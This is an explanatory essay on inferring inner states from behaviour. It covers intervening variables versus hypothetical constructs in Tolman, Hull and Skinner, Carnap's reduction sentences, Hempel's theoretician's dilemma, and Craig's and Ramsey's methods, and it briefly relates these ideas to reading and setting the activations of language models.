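# Inferring Inner States from Behaviour: Intervening Variables, Hypothetical Constructs and the Internals of AI Models

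## What it means to infer an inner state from behaviour

Inferring an inner state from behaviour means observing what an organism or machine does under known conditions and concluding that something inside it is in a particular state. People often do this in ordinary talk, as when they say that a man drinks because he is thirsty or a child hides because she is afraid. From the 1930s onward, experimental psychologists argued over what such statements mean and what evidence could support them. People who study AI language models now face the same questions when they try to decide whether a model's answers are enough to conclude that it believes or wants something.

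An experimenter takes away a laboratory rat's water bottle for a day. When the bottle comes back, the rat drinks a lot. If it has to press a bar to get water, it presses often. If the experimenter adds bitter quinine to the water, the rat keeps drinking at a concentration that a rat not deprived of water refuses. The psychologist Neal Miller measured thirst in all three ways. Most people would call the rat thirsty, but it is not obvious what the word adds to the list of behaviours. It may be a short name for the list. It may also carry a prediction that the rat will do other things of the same sort, such as running faster down an alley with water at the end. Or it may mean that the day without water changed something in the rat's blood or brain, and that this one change now causes all three behaviours.

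### Terms between stimulus and response

Edward Tolman, who studied rats in mazes at Berkeley, wanted terms for inner states because they would make behaviour simpler to study. According to UTEP's teaching page *Edward Tolman*, his most systematic account of them came in a 1938 paper on the choice point, the place in a maze where a rat can turn left or right. How often it turns each way depends on its feeding schedule and what lies at the end of each alley, among other things. Tolman treated the proportion of turns as a function of all these conditions, and he thought nobody could ever chart the whole function. Even five conditions with ten settings each give 100,000 combinations. He therefore broke the function into parts. He proposed that the feeding schedule alone determines a quantity called demand, that the other conditions determine quantities of their own, and that behaviour depends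 on these few quantities. An experimenter can then vary one condition at a time, testing fifty settings in all, and work out the rest from a rule for combining the parts.

MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948), two psychologists at Minnesota, did not find this argument very convincing. Even a function of one condition has more values than anyone can test, and an experimenter who has measured each function separately must still test a fair number of combinations to learn whether they combine as supposed. They accepted only that such variables are convenient, as "demand" is a handy name for the effect of a feeding schedule. Tolman's definition did not require anything in the rat to correspond to that name. Edward Wasserman wrote in 1981 that Tolman's variables were "in his mind, but not necessarily in the rat's" (quoted by Leising and Stahlman in *Toward a Selectionist Future in Comparative Cognition*).

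The point about combinations turns out to matter for thirst itself. Verplanck and Hayes (1953), in *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule*, gave twelve male rats food and water, only one of the two, or neither, for 21 hours. After a further half hour with nothing, they measured what each rat took in during one hour. Every rat went through every treatment, and the average amounts of water were these:

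| What the rats had for the 21 hours | Water drunk when offered water only | Water drunk when offered food and water |
|---|---|---|
| Food, no water | 14.0 g | 15.9 g |
| Neither | 4.2 g | 10.1 g |
| Food and water | 3.2 g | 4.8 g |
| Water, no food | 1.1 g | 7.3 g |

If hours without water determined thirst, and thirst determined drinking, rats deprived only of water should have drunk as much as rats deprived of both food and water, since both groups had gone 21½ hours without water. When offered water alone, the rats that had been given food drank 14 grams, while those deprived of both drank about 4, which is not significantly more than rats deprived of neither. So a Tolman-style variable called "thirst" that depends only on hours without water fails here. The figures fit two explanations. The fasting rats may have been less thirsty because they had eaten no dry chow, or they may have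 been thirsty but drunk less because they were hungry. Verplanck and Hayes remark that a strong hunger drive seems to suppress drinking.

Clark Hull, at Yale, wanted terms of the same kind, but quantitative. Hull (1937), in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*, observed that people had long attributed adaptive behaviour to a special agent called "mind", and he meant to derive it from quantitative postulates instead. In his chain of equations, the number of rewarded trials and factors such as the delay of the reward determine habit strength, while hours of deprivation determine drive. The two combine into a reaction potential, from which the theory derives measurable results such as how quickly the rat responds, how probable the response is, and how long it persists once the rewards stop. Hull held that a term is safe to use when it is "securely anchored to observables on both sides",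 that is, when one equation ties it to what the experimenter did and another to what the animal does. In *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, he granted that anyone can write such an equation with the function left unspecified, and that the hard part is finding the function. He also wrote freely about processes in nerves and muscles. This mixture of equations and physiology prompted MacCorquodale and Meehl to separate intervening variables, which only summarise laws connecting observable quantities, from hypothetical constructs, whose use implies that some unobserved thing or process exists.

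B. F. Skinner argued in his 1953 textbook that psychology could explain behaviour without referring to inner states. His example, in a chapter available online as the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Why Organisms Behave* (2014), was the sentence "He drinks because he is thirsty". If being thirsty means only having a tendency to drink, the sentence repeats itself. If it means that an inner condition causes the drinking, somebody has to find out about that condition, and Skinner thought people usually infer it either from the drinking or from the lack of water. An observer who calls a rat thirsty because it drinks has explained the drinking by the drinking. An observer who calls it thirsty because it has had no water for a day is still relying on the day without water, and the word "thirsty" adds nothing. Nor could anyone in 1953 produce the condition at will, except by outside means such as withholding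 water, salting the food or making the animal sweat. Skinner also argued that if deprivation reliably produces the inner condition, and the inner condition reliably produces drinking, then deprivation reliably produces drinking, and an experimenter can study that relation directly. He did not deny that inner states exist, but he called them "not relevant in a functional analysis", by which he meant an account that ties behaviour to outside conditions an experimenter can change.

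Skinner also had a practical worry. In *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?* (1950), he complained that a psychologist who says an animal acts as it does because it expects food must then explain the expectancy, which is at least as hard as explaining the behaviour, and is likely to forget to do so. Leising and Stahlman still make this complaint about research on animal cognition. They quote Russell Church, who studied how rats time intervals. Church first treated an "internal clock" as a metaphor, looked for its properties in the rats' behaviour, and by his own account came to believe that the clock existed.

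Skinner's argument is partly logical and partly based on what psychologists could measure in his day. The logical part is the charge of circularity, which holds against anyone whose only evidence for a state is the behaviour that the state is supposed to explain. But Skinner conceded that independent information about the inner condition would let a psychologist predict drinking without knowing the animal's past. He also conceded that the condition would then be the better kind of variable, because it is present now, while the last drink may have been long ago. He set this possibility aside because such information was seldom, if ever, available. Where it is available, all that remains of his objection is that one must still find out what caused the condition, which few people would dispute.

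### Dispositions and reduction sentences

On a more modest reading, "thirsty" describes a disposition, a property defined by what would happen under given conditions. A thirsty rat is one that would drink if it had the chance. This says more than that the rat drank, but it makes no claim about hidden causes. Solubility is the usual example of a disposition. Electrical resistance is another, because when we state a wire's resistance we are stating how much current a given voltage would drive through it.

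That sounds easy to define, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap showed that it isn't. Carnap (1936), in *Testability and Meaning*, tried the obvious definition of "soluble in water". Write W(x, t) for "x is in water at time t", D(x, t) for "x dissolves at time t", and S(x) for "x is soluble". The definition would then run:

S(x) ↔ for every t, [W(x, t) → D(x, t)]

In words, a thing is soluble if and only if, whenever it is in water, it dissolves. This definition fails for a wooden match that burnt up yesterday and never touched water. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. The match was never in water, so W is false of it at every moment and the bracket is true at every moment. The definition therefore makes the match soluble, even though wood does not dissolve.

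Carnap's replacement was what he called a reduction sentence, which puts the test condition first:

For every x and every t, W(x, t) → [S(x) ↔ D(x, t)]

If a thing is in water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This rule does not determine whether a wooden match that has never been in water is soluble. Carnap accepted that the word "soluble" is undefined in such cases until someone supplies more laws. One such law might be that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Since other pieces of wood have been in water without dissolving, the match then counts as insoluble. The word is still undefined for any substance of which no sample has ever been in water, though further laws may reduce the number of such cases.

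A reduction sentence for thirst might be that if a rat has water in front of it, then it is thirsty if and only if it drinks. This doesn't settle whether the rat is thirsty on a day when its bottle is missing, which is just when most people would call it thirsty. A psychologist can narrow the gap by adding tests, one for bar pressing and one for quinine. Carnap noticed that a single reduction sentence of this form is only a convention about how to use a word, but that several sentences for the same word make a factual claim, because together they imply that the tests agree. Physicists can measure an electric current by the heat in the conductor, by the swing of a magnetic needle or by the silver that the current separates out of a solution, and only experiment can show that the needle and the silver give the same answer. In the same way, a psychologist who uses one word for the drinking,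 the pressing and the tolerance of quinine is making a claim about rats that could turn out false.

If a rat counts as thirsty when it drinks more than an undeprived rat does in the same test, the figures from Verplanck and Hayes give conflicting results. Rats deprived of both food and water were not thirsty by the test with water alone, but they were by the test with food and water together, in which they drank twice as much as the undeprived rats. The two results cannot both be right about the same rats at the start of the hour, unless one of the tests interferes with what it measures. Eating dry chow during the hour may have made the rats thirsty, or hunger may have blocked drinking in rats that were thirsty all along. C. B. Martin described the first kind of problem in general terms, where applying the test changes the disposition, and Alexander Bird described the second, where something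 stops a disposition from showing although it is still there. According to *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions*, most philosophers think such counterexamples refute the simple formula "it would do this if that happened", though a few still defend it.

Dispositions also differ in how many ways they can show. *The Semantics and Ontology of Dispositions* contrasts solubility, which shows only when a thing is in a liquid, with bravery, which people display through very different behaviour depending on the situation. Thirst is more like bravery. A list of tests for it could always be extended, so to find out whether the word names one thing, we have to ask what makes them all tests of thirst.

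### Two attitudes to unobserved states

Instrumentalism is the view that talk about unobserved states should be judged by how well it organises and predicts observations. For an instrumentalist, the term "thirst" is worth using if it helps a psychologist predict drinking and bar pressing, and there is no further question of whether thirst really exists.

Realism is the view that claims about inner states aim to be true of those unobserved states, and that evidence can justify us in believing them. For a realist, two theories of thirst could predict the same measurements of a rat's behaviour, and one could still be wrong about the rat's inner state.

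Neither attitude settles what any particular psychologist meant by a term. MacCorquodale and Meehl accepted that science can progress on a purely "as if" basis, but they doubted that Hull had worked that way, because he seemed to think the events in his diagrams might actually have occurred inside his animals.

### What a language model has inside it

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each word or piece of a word that might come next. To write a reply, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The program works by multiplying and adding numbers of two kinds.

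A large model has billions of weights. Training adjusts them gradually so that the model's predictions fit a huge body of text, and in ordinary use they then stay fixed. The activations are the numbers that the model computes while it processes a particular input, and they change with every input. The model first turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and then passes these lists through a series of layers, commonly dozens. Each layer uses its own weights to combine the numbers in a list with one another and with numbers from earlier words, then passes the revised lists to the next layer. The last layer's output gives the probabilities for the next word. In Skinner's terms, the weights hold what is left of the model's history, and the activations are a current condition.

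Researchers often treat a list of activations as a point in space, with one axis for each number. A direction in that space is another list of the same length, which gives the proportions in which to move along the axes. In a toy model with three activations, the point might be (2, −1, 4) and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the point's position along the direction, 1.2 + 0 + 3.2 = 4.4. Adding three times the direction moves the point three units further, to (3.8, −1, 6.4), and its position along the direction becomes 7.4. Real models have thousands of axes, but the arithmetic is the same. A researcher who suspects that some direction tracks a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true, can look for it by training a small classifier called a probe.

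Anyone who holds a model's weights can therefore record its inner condition at any layer without waiting for the behaviour, and can set that condition to a chosen value and let the computation continue. Skinner said nobody could do this with a thirsty animal. Psychologists had a word for the rat's state and several ways of producing it, but they lacked the instruments to observe it. The model's state can be read exactly, but we lack an account of what the numbers represent. The arithmetic does not settle whether the reading of 4.4 is an amount of anything, be it confidence in a statement, the formality of the prose, or some mixture that nobody has a word for.

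## Telling an intervening variable from a hypothetical construct

A named number may be an amount of something, or it may be part of a formula that somebody found convenient to name. Psychologists in the 1940s used many such numbers and often did not say which kind they meant. MacCorquodale and Meehl noticed two opposite habits among their colleagues. Some used "hypothetical" almost as an insult and apologised whenever they went beyond the data, although physicists talked freely about atoms and mesons. Others argued that if physicists could posit neutrons, psychologists could posit a dammed-up libido, as if all unobserved things were equally respectable. MacCorquodale and Meehl wanted a way to check what a term commits its user to.

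### Words, laws and groupings

They began with two terms from electricity, "resistance" and "electron". Resistance is a disposition, and to state a wire's resistance is only to state how much current a given voltage would drive through it. Physicists believe in electrons because of what they observe, but by "electron" they mean a thing of some sort, not a list of observations, however long.

People can disagree about whether a theorist who uses a term like "drive" or Freud's "super-ego" has posited "a thing of some sort". MacCorquodale and Meehl therefore proposed three tests that do not depend on the word "thing".

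The first test concerns the vocabulary of a theorist's statements about a term. If the term is an intervening variable, every other word in those statements can be reduced to things an experimenter can observe, either by explicit definition or by Carnap's reduction sentences. Statements about resistance, for example, need only voltage and current, whereas statements about electrons also need terms such as the mass of a particle, which no set of meter readings defines. MacCorquodale and Meehl allowed the word "state" because calling something a state of the organism means only that it is inside the organism.

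Another test is the logical relation between a claim and the law that supports it. A wire has the stated resistance if and only if its current follows its voltage in the stated way, so the truth of this law is both necessary and sufficient for the truth of the claim about resistance. For a hypothetical construct, the truth of the law is only necessary. The theory implies the law, so a false law refutes the theory, but a true law does not establish it, because another theory might imply the same law.

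The last test is whether a theorist can calculate the value by grouping terms that already appear in the empirical equations. This works for an intervening variable such as resistance, which is voltage divided by current, but not for a property of a hypothetical construct, such as the mass of an electron. MacCorquodale and Meehl were less sure of this test than of the other two, though they could not think of an exception.

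A gas shows all three at work. If a sealed cylinder stays at one temperature, its pressure P multiplied by its volume V comes to the same number K however far someone pushes in the piston. That is an empirical law, PV = K. The kinetic theory derives it from the hypothesis that a gas consists of small particles that obey the laws of mechanics. In the textbook version, n particles of mass m fly about in a cubical box with sides of length L. A particle that hits a wall at speed s bounces back at the same speed, so its momentum changes by 2ms. It hits that wall again after crossing the box and returning, which takes a time of 2L/s. Its average push on the wall is therefore 2ms divided by 2L/s, or ms²/L. Dividing by the wall's area, L², gives its share of the pressure, ms²/V. Now add up all n particles. Their motion divides equally among three dimensions, so the average of s² is a third of the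 average squared speed, v², and

PV = nmv²/3

At a fixed temperature, the average kinetic energy, mv²/2, does not change, so the right-hand side is constant and PV = K.

The kinetic theory cannot be deduced from the law. Suppose a chemist measures K and finds that it is 12. According to the kinetic theory, nmv² is then 36. The gas might have a total mass nm of 4 and a v² of 9, or a total mass of 9 and a v² of 4. The measurement gives the chemist no reason to choose either pair, or to break K down into mass and speed at all. The derivation of the law from the theory also relies on two statements that have no counterpart in the law, that there are particles and that they strike the walls. These are existence propositions, statements that some entity, state or process occurs. MacCorquodale and Meehl call what such statements add to the observed relations "surplus meaning", a term they took from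 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

### Hull's habit strength

Their main example was Hull's equation for habit strength, the quantity that grows as a rat is rewarded for a response:

Habit strength = M × (1 − e^(−kw)) × e^(−jt) × e^(−ut′) × (1 − e^(−iN))

Here w is the amount of each reward, t is the delay before the reward arrives, t′ is the interval between the signal and the response, and N is the number of rewarded trials. An experimenter can measure all four with a scale, a clock or a tally. M is the maximum habit strength, and k, j, u and i are constants fitted to the data. The two factors containing "1 −" rise from 0 towards 1 as the reward gets larger and the number of trials increases. The other two fall from 1 as the delays lengthen.

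For example, suppose M is 100, i is 0.03, and the amount of reward, its delay and the signal's timing give factors of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. After 30 rewarded trials, the last factor is 1 − e^(−0.9), or about 0.593, and habit strength is 100 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.593, or about 40.6. After 60 trials it is about 57.1. However long training continues, habit strength cannot pass 68.4, the product of M and the first three factors.

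Hull named the whole product but none of its factors. MacCorquodale and Meehl pointed out that he could have named the last factor by itself, and they proposed "cumulative reinforcement". In the example, its value is 0.593 after 30 trials. Cumulative reinforcement is defined only by its place in the equation, so it exists, in what they called a trivial sense, if the rat's responses depend on w, t, t′ and N as the equation specifies, and otherwise it doesn't exist at all.

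The same holds for any other way of carving up the product. MacCorquodale and Meehl put the number of equivalent sets of intervening variables at 15, which is the number of ways of sorting four factors into groups:

| How the four factors are sorted | Number of ways | One example, with the values above |
|---|---|---|
| All in one group | 1 | 0.406 |
| Three together, one alone | 4 | 0.684 and 0.593 |
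| Two pairs | 3 | 0.72 and 0.564 |
| One pair, two alone | 6 | 0.72, 0.95 and 0.593 |
| Each alone | 1 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.593 |

The product of M and all the entries in any row is 40.6, apart from rounding. All 15 sets predict the same behaviour from every rat on every trial, so no experiment on these four conditions can favour one set over another. A theorist may also put a factor in the denominator. Dividing by e^(ut′), which is about 1.053 here, has the same effect as multiplying by 0.95, and e^(ut′) could have its own name too. The theorist could also do without names altogether. Hull had data on how the persistence of a response depends on the number of rewards and the hours of hunger, and he could have written that relation directly, without mentioning habit strength.

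MacCorquodale and Meehl argued that habit strength and e^(ut′) have the same standing in the equation. They found it plausible that habit strength is a state of the rat, left behind by the rewarded trials, while e^(ut′) is only a mathematical term, but they said the equation doesn't support this distinction. Treating either quantity as a state requires adding an existence proposition. This is possible even for e^(ut′). One could propose that a signal sets nerve circuits reverberating and that e^(ut′) reflects how far the reverberation has died away by the time the rat responds. With such a proposal added, the theory can be false even if the equation fits perfectly.

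The argument applies only to evidence that the equation already covers. If a brain lesion flattened the curves for amount and delay without changing the other two, that would be a reason to pair those two factors. But the lesion would be a new variable, and the result would be a new law. Hull's names are still convenient despite this argument.

### How an intervening variable can still be wrong

MacCorquodale and Meehl write that convenience is the only rule for choosing an intervening variable. That is true of the first equation that introduces the term. Once the theorist ties the same term to a second measure, the two measures have to agree, and there are grounds to reject the term if they don't. Carnap had made this point about electric current, and Hull's theory contains a much stricter case of it.

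Hull tied the reaction potential at the end of his chain to three measures: the speed of a response, its probability and its persistence after the rewards stop. Reaction potential fluctuates from moment to moment in his theory, so comparing two animals by speed requires their average speeds rather than single responses. Suppose that rat A takes one second on average to respond and rat B takes two. A then has the higher reaction potential, so it must also keep responding longer after the food stops. If B keeps responding longer, by more than measurement error could explain, at least one of Hull's equations is false.

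MacCorquodale and Meehl concluded that if a single quantity such as reaction potential determines average speed, probability and persistence, the three must correlate perfectly across animals, though the relation may be curved. Only measurement error could weaken the correlation, because Hull had allowed no other source of variation inside the rat that could do so. MacCorquodale and Meehl did not know whether rats behave this way and left the question to experiment. Perfect correlation is a strong requirement for three measures of behaviour, but Hull could impose it without saying anything about nerves. Reaction potential can therefore be a pure intervening variable and still be wrong, provided the error is in a law about observable things.

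### How a summary turns into a thing

Hull sometimes included physiology in his theory. He measured inhibition, the tendency not to respond, in a unit he called the pav, which he defined by how many pavs it takes to cancel a reaction potential of a certain size. This definition makes no claim about the body. But in the surrounding text, he said inhibition wears off with time because the bloodstream carries away an inhibitory substance. If a chemist looked for that substance and found nothing, Hull's explanation would fail, but his equation for inhibition would still hold.

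MacCorquodale and Meehl thought that equations can introduce hypothetical constructs and that prose can introduce intervening variables. In the derivation of the gas law, the step that keeps mv²/2 the same is pure mathematics, but nobody can use it without being told that m is the mass of a particle and v its speed. Skinner defined emotion in words alone, as a state of the organism that alters how strongly it responds. His "emotion" is still an intervening variable, because he said nothing about the state except which stimuli bring it on and what it does to responding.

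In his 1938 paper, Tolman illustrated his intervening variables with one of Hull's diagrams, which included hypothetical constructs. One symbol stood for the slight eating movements that a rat supposedly begins to make on its way to food, and another for the sensations those movements produce. Whether the movements occur is a question of fact, and Neal Miller had already found some direct evidence of them without opening up an animal. A hypothetical construct can therefore be observable. The example also counts against Hull's own rule that a term is safe when equations anchor it to observables on both sides. MacCorquodale and Meehl took him to mean that a term is acceptable only if it is anchored in this way, and they thought the rule too strict because it would have forbidden one of his best ideas.

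The case that worried them most came from psychoanalysis. A writer introduces "libido" as a general name for a person's sexual needs or basic strivings, and readers have no reason to object. Some pages later, the writer describes libido as flowing, being dammed up by an obstacle, running back into earlier channels and sticking to objects. In one of Freud's earlier views, its energy also turns into anxiety. The writer now uses these properties to explain puzzling behaviour, but the explanations work only if something in the person has the properties, and a name for a set of needs does not. Because the writer never says that the term is being used differently, readers are not prompted to ask for evidence.

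Tough-minded critics usually complained that libido is unobservable, hypothetical or not statistical. MacCorquodale and Meehl called these complaints naive, since they would also rule out much good physics. They objected instead that writers introduced existence propositions unannounced, a few at a time, as they needed them, and that nobody could seriously believe these propositions given what anatomists already knew. The nervous system contains no fluid-filled pipes, and no known property of nervous tissue behaves like fluid in a pipe.

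The second complaint rests on a requirement that they placed on hypothetical constructs but not on intervening variables. The supposed entity or process has to be compatible with what is known in general, and especially at the next lower level of explanation, which for psychology is the physiology of the nervous system. Skinner supposed nothing about the inside of the animal, so no discovery about the inside could contradict him. If a physiologist's account failed to yield his laws of behaviour, he could reply that the account must be incomplete.

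The requirement can rule out less than the remark about pipes suggests, as MacCorquodale and Meehl admitted in thanking the philosopher Herbert Feigl for a clarification. The pipes are only imagery. Without them, the theory of libido describes a quantity that builds up when one outlet closes and then appears at another. Some undiscovered process in nervous tissue might follow that pattern without otherwise resembling a fluid, and this would be enough to vindicate the construct. MacCorquodale and Meehl doubted that any neural process has the right combination of properties, but they called this a best guess, and it can't be more than that while the lower science is unfinished.

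Some behaviourists have denied that the lower level has any bearing on psychology. Wilson (2001), in *Some Notes on Theoretical Constructs*, maintains that no amount of physiology could overturn a carefully established law relating a dog's conditioning to the gap between the bell and the food. He is right about laws of that kind, and MacCorquodale and Meehl would have agreed. But Wilson also discusses Pavlov, who explained conditioning by supposed activities of the cerebral cortex, and grants that physiologists could examine the cortex and that their findings counted against Pavlov. He even says such constructs have an advantage over purely verbal ones, because observation can refute them. Under the 1948 requirement, a theory that makes claims about the cortex must be consistent with what physiologists find there.

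When MacCorquodale and Meehl said that a process really exists in an organism, they meant "exists" in the same sense as anyone who says that Singapore exists, and they expected the ordinary standards of evidence to apply. They did not think they were taking sides on any deep question about reality.

### Whether the line is sharp

Tolman's variables had served as the model of pure intervening variables, but he rejected that description in an autobiographical essay of 1952, which Ritchie (1964) reprinted with notes in *Edward Chace Tolman*. He wrote that MacCorquodale and Meehl had done a great service by separating a variable's functional relations from its "constitutive properties", meaning what the state or process is like in itself. But he now held that "all theories really use 'hypothetical constructs'" and that theorists differ only in how openly they state the properties they assume.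 He thought nobody could argue fruitfully about how a variable relates stimulus to response without at least implying something about what it is. He described his own theory as a pseudo-brain model, full of hypothetical constructs in the 1948 sense, and added that it was far more "pseudo" than "brain".

The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because Tolman kept the distinction between the two sorts of claim. He denied that any working theorist has a concept used only for claims of the first sort. He seems to be right about Hull's inhibition, since the word refers to both an equation and a substance in the blood. But cumulative reinforcement seems to be a a counterexample, because a theorist can use that term for 1 − e^(−iN) without implying anything about the rat. The tests of 1948 work best when applied to one statement at a time, since a single term can occur in both kinds of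 statement and it is useful to know which kind the evidence supports.

Historians still disagree over which kind of variable Tolman's were. Ritchie's footnotes describe them as dispositions, names for ways of behaving rather than for events inside the animal. Amundson (1983), in *E. C. Tolman and the Intervening Variable*, concluded from Tolman's philosophical background and writings on method that he was a realist, and that both behaviourists and their critics had misread his intervening variable. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues instead that Tolman never gave up instrumentalism. Delmore's best evidence is a passage from 1959, the year Tolman died, in which Tolman calls his inner variables "merely an aid to thinking" and says that we see only the conditions and the behaviour.

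The statements of 1952 and 1959 may answer different questions, one about how much a model implies and the other about whether its user believes it, so their apparent contradiction may not be real. An engineer can calculate with an imaginary fluid that has a definite density and pressure without thinking that the fluid exists. Likewise, the parts of Tolman's model could have had properties of their own, making the model more than a summary of laws, even if he treated them only as aids for deriving predictions. If so, his terms would be hypothetical constructs by the tests of 1948, and he would still have been an instrumentalist about them.

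It is hard to tell whether Tolman's best-known term, the cognitive map, refers to an intervening variable or a hypothetical construct. In 1948, the year of MacCorquodale and Meehl's paper, Tolman wrote that as a rat learns a maze "something like a field map of the environment gets established in the rat's brain". Most later readers have taken this to mean that a stored representation of the layout exists in the rat. Delmore thinks it was a figure of speech, taken from diagrams that Tolman had been drawing since the early 1930s to show the causes at work in a decision. He notes that Tolman hardly mentioned the maps again in his remaining years.

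MacCorquodale and Meehl returned to the subject in a long 1954 chapter on Tolman, and the parts Delmore quotes read like their complaint about libido. They thought Tolman's map was a metaphor that hid some serious gaps in the theory. They also foresaw that readers would assume it had the ordinary properties of maps, although Tolman had not included those properties in his definitions.

One of Tolman's own experiments shows how this can lead to mistakes. He, Ritchie and another colleague trained rats to cross a round arena and follow a path with several turns to a box of food. They then replaced the path with many straight ones that fanned out from the arena. Some rats chose the one that led to where the food had been, although they had never walked it. Writers who believe in the stored map often cite this as proof that the rats had worked out the direction of the food from their knowledge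 of the layout. Delmore points out that a lamp shone on the place where the food was, and that the rats could see it during both the training and the test. They could have walked towards the lamp. The experiment supports the claim that some rats take the direct path after this training, but not the further claim that they have a map inside, because a rat without a map could have done the same.

Other psychologists joined the argument in the 1950s. Melvin Marx posed the choice as a question in the title of *Intervening variable or hypothetical construct?* (1951), while Rommetveit defended surplus meanings in *Model construction in psychology* (1955). Part of the dispute was whether a science loses anything by doing without surplus meanings. The logicians Frank Ramsey and William Craig had each found a general way to state what a theory implies about observable things without using its theoretical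 terms. Meehl turned next to a practical question. In 1955 he and Lee Cronbach asked how a psychologist should gather evidence for a property that no single measure defines, a question they called construct validity.

Wilson, writing half a century after the original paper, kept the distinction but thought hypothetical constructs should be divided into three kinds. The first kind belongs to another field of observation, as when a psychologist uses "memory trace" to mean a change in nerve cells. The second is unobservable in principle, and Wilson puts Freud's id here. The third is the sort of thing the science already deals with but nobody has yet managed to see, as when an astronomer explains an irregularity in a planet's orbit by an unseen planet. Wilson accepts only the third kind. He thinks psychologists can delete the id and the memory trace from their theories and predict behaviour just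 as well.

Wilson's scheme runs into difficulty with expectancy. When he predicts that he will type another sentence, he can observe himself predicting it, so he counts the prediction as an observed event. When a psychologist says that a rat predicts food, Wilson classes the prediction with the id, as unobservable in principle. But this follows only if the psychologist means something that is not in the rat's body. If the psychologist means a process in the rat's brain, the claim is like the one about memory traces, and someone with the right instruments could check it. The word "expectancy" could mean either, so one has to ask what else would have to be true of the rat if it expected food, and whether any of it goes beyond how the rat was trained and what it then did.

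## Deciding whether a claim should say more than the behavioural laws

In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues defined expectancy using only training and behaviour, in a passage that Carl Hempel quotes in *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958). Under their definition, a rat expects food at a certain place if, when it is hungry, has been trained to reach food by one path, and is put back on that path with the way blocked and other paths open, it will run down the path pointing to that place. Applying the definition doesn't require looking inside the rat, and nothing found there could contradict it. A rat that has never seen the maze satisfies the definition automatically, which is the flaw Carnap found in the obvious definition of "soluble", but a reduction sentence repairs this. The remaining question is whether psychologists have any reason to want "expects" to mean more.

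### Skinner's case for skipping the inner link

Skinner thought they had none, because a single law can connect deprivation to behaviour without the middle link, thirst. Suppose a rat's thirst, in made-up units, is twice the number of hours it has gone without water, and the rat presses a bar five times an hour for each unit of thirst. After 12 hours its thirst is 24 and it presses 120 times an hour. Multiplying the hours by ten gives the same answer without mentioning thirst. An experimenter who wants to predict or control the pressing has to know or set the hours anyway, so Skinner wrote that by leaving out the middle link "we may avoid many tiresome and exhausting digressions".

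The logic is sound, but as Skinner said, it depends on the chain having no "weak spot". If thirst also depends on how much salt the rat has eaten, hours without water alone don't determine it. Skinner could add salt to his list of outside conditions, but he could not add differences between rats that nobody can trace to such conditions, such as how well their kidneys hold water. The direct law would then predict only an average, and measuring the inner condition would predict better.

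Hull asked why anyone should use several equations where one would do. He answered that a rat may respond weeks after its last rewarded trial, and he found it hard to believe that an event could still act as a cause long after it had ended. He therefore introduced habit strength as something present in the rat that carries the effect. Hempel thought this sounded rather metaphysical but saw a practical point in it. Laws that connect events separated by a stretch of time tend to have exceptions, and a theory of what happens in between can often account for them. For example, a law connecting rewarded trials to later responses fails if the rat injures its brain in the meantime.

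### The theoretician's dilemma

Hempel turned the question that Skinner and Hull had raised into an argument about every science:

1. The terms and principles of a theory either serve their purpose or do not.
2. If they do, they establish definite connections among observable phenomena. Laws that link the observable phenomena directly could establish the same connections, so the terms and principles are unnecessary.
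3. If they don't serve their purpose, they are surely unnecessary.
4. Therefore they are unnecessary.

Step 2 is plainly right in some cases. The rule that wood floats on water and iron sinks has exceptions, because some heavy woods sink and a hollow iron ball can float. A better rule is that a solid floats if its specific gravity, which is its weight divided by its volume, is lower than the liquid's. An iron ball that weighs 800 grams and takes up 1,000 cubic centimetres has a specific gravity of 0.8, against 1 for water, so it floats. But a physicist can drop the term "specific gravity" and directly compare weight divided by volume for the solid and the liquid.

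This works because "specific gravity" has an explicit definition. Words such as "soluble" and "thirsty" have only reduction sentences, so there is no equivalent phrase to replace them. Hempel used the results of Craig and Ramsey to examine whether step 2 also holds for these words.

### Craig's theorem

A small theory about rats given a bar and a bottle of bitter water consists of three claims: rats that have gone a day without water are thirsty, thirsty rats press the bar, and thirsty rats drink the bitter water. Two consequences of the theory don't contain the word "thirsty": rats that have gone a day without water press the bar, and they drink the bitter water. Any observation that can be deduced from another using the original theory can also be deduced using these two sentences alone.

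Craig proved that a replacement of this kind exists for any theory that meets mild conditions. There must be a mechanical way to tell which words belong to the theory, which of them are observational, which statements are postulates and which proofs are valid. A machine can work through all the proofs and write down each theorem that contains only observational words. The list has the right content, but it can't yet serve as a set of postulates, because nobody can tell how long to wait for a given sentence to appear. Craig solved this by repeating each sentence as many times as its place in the list. If "rats that have gone a day without water drink the bitter water" comes fourth, the postulate is that sentence four times over, joined by "and". Anyone can check it by counting the repetitions, running the machine until it has written four sentences, and comparing the fourth with the repeated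 sentence.

The theorem removes every theoretical word, and so every statement that an inner state exists, but keeps all the deductive connections among observations. It doesn't show that rats have no state of thirst, since the new system contains no statement about whether they do. A scientist also needs the original theory to obtain its replacement, because the machine has to search the original theory's proofs. And the method always produces infinitely many postulates, even for the thirst theory, where two would do, and Craig admitted that they "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight".

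Theories in psychology often fail to meet the conditions of Craig's theorem because their connection to observation is vague. Hempel suggested that rules stated as probabilities could capture some of this vagueness, and the theorem would still apply to a theory with such rules.

### Ramsey sentences

Ramsey's method keeps the structure of the theory and removes only the names. For the thirst theory, write D for "has gone a day without water", P for "presses the bar" and Q for "drinks the bitter water". The Ramsey sentence is:

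There is a property X such that, for every rat r, [D(r) → X(r)] and [X(r) → P(r)] and [X(r) → Q(r)]

This single sentence has the same observational consequences as the theory. The word "thirst" and its everyday associations are gone, but the claim that some property connects the deprivation to the behaviour remains. Hempel concluded that Ramsey sentences avoid hypothetical entities "only in letter".

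In this example the existence claim is very weak. X can be any property, including that of having gone a day without water. Deprived rats have that property, and if the two behavioural laws are true, rats that have it press the bar and drink the bitter water. The Ramsey sentence is therefore true whenever those laws are, even if nothing in the rat corresponds to thirst. A psychologist who means more than this must say what sort of property X is, for instance a state of the blood, and that further claim is an existence proposition.

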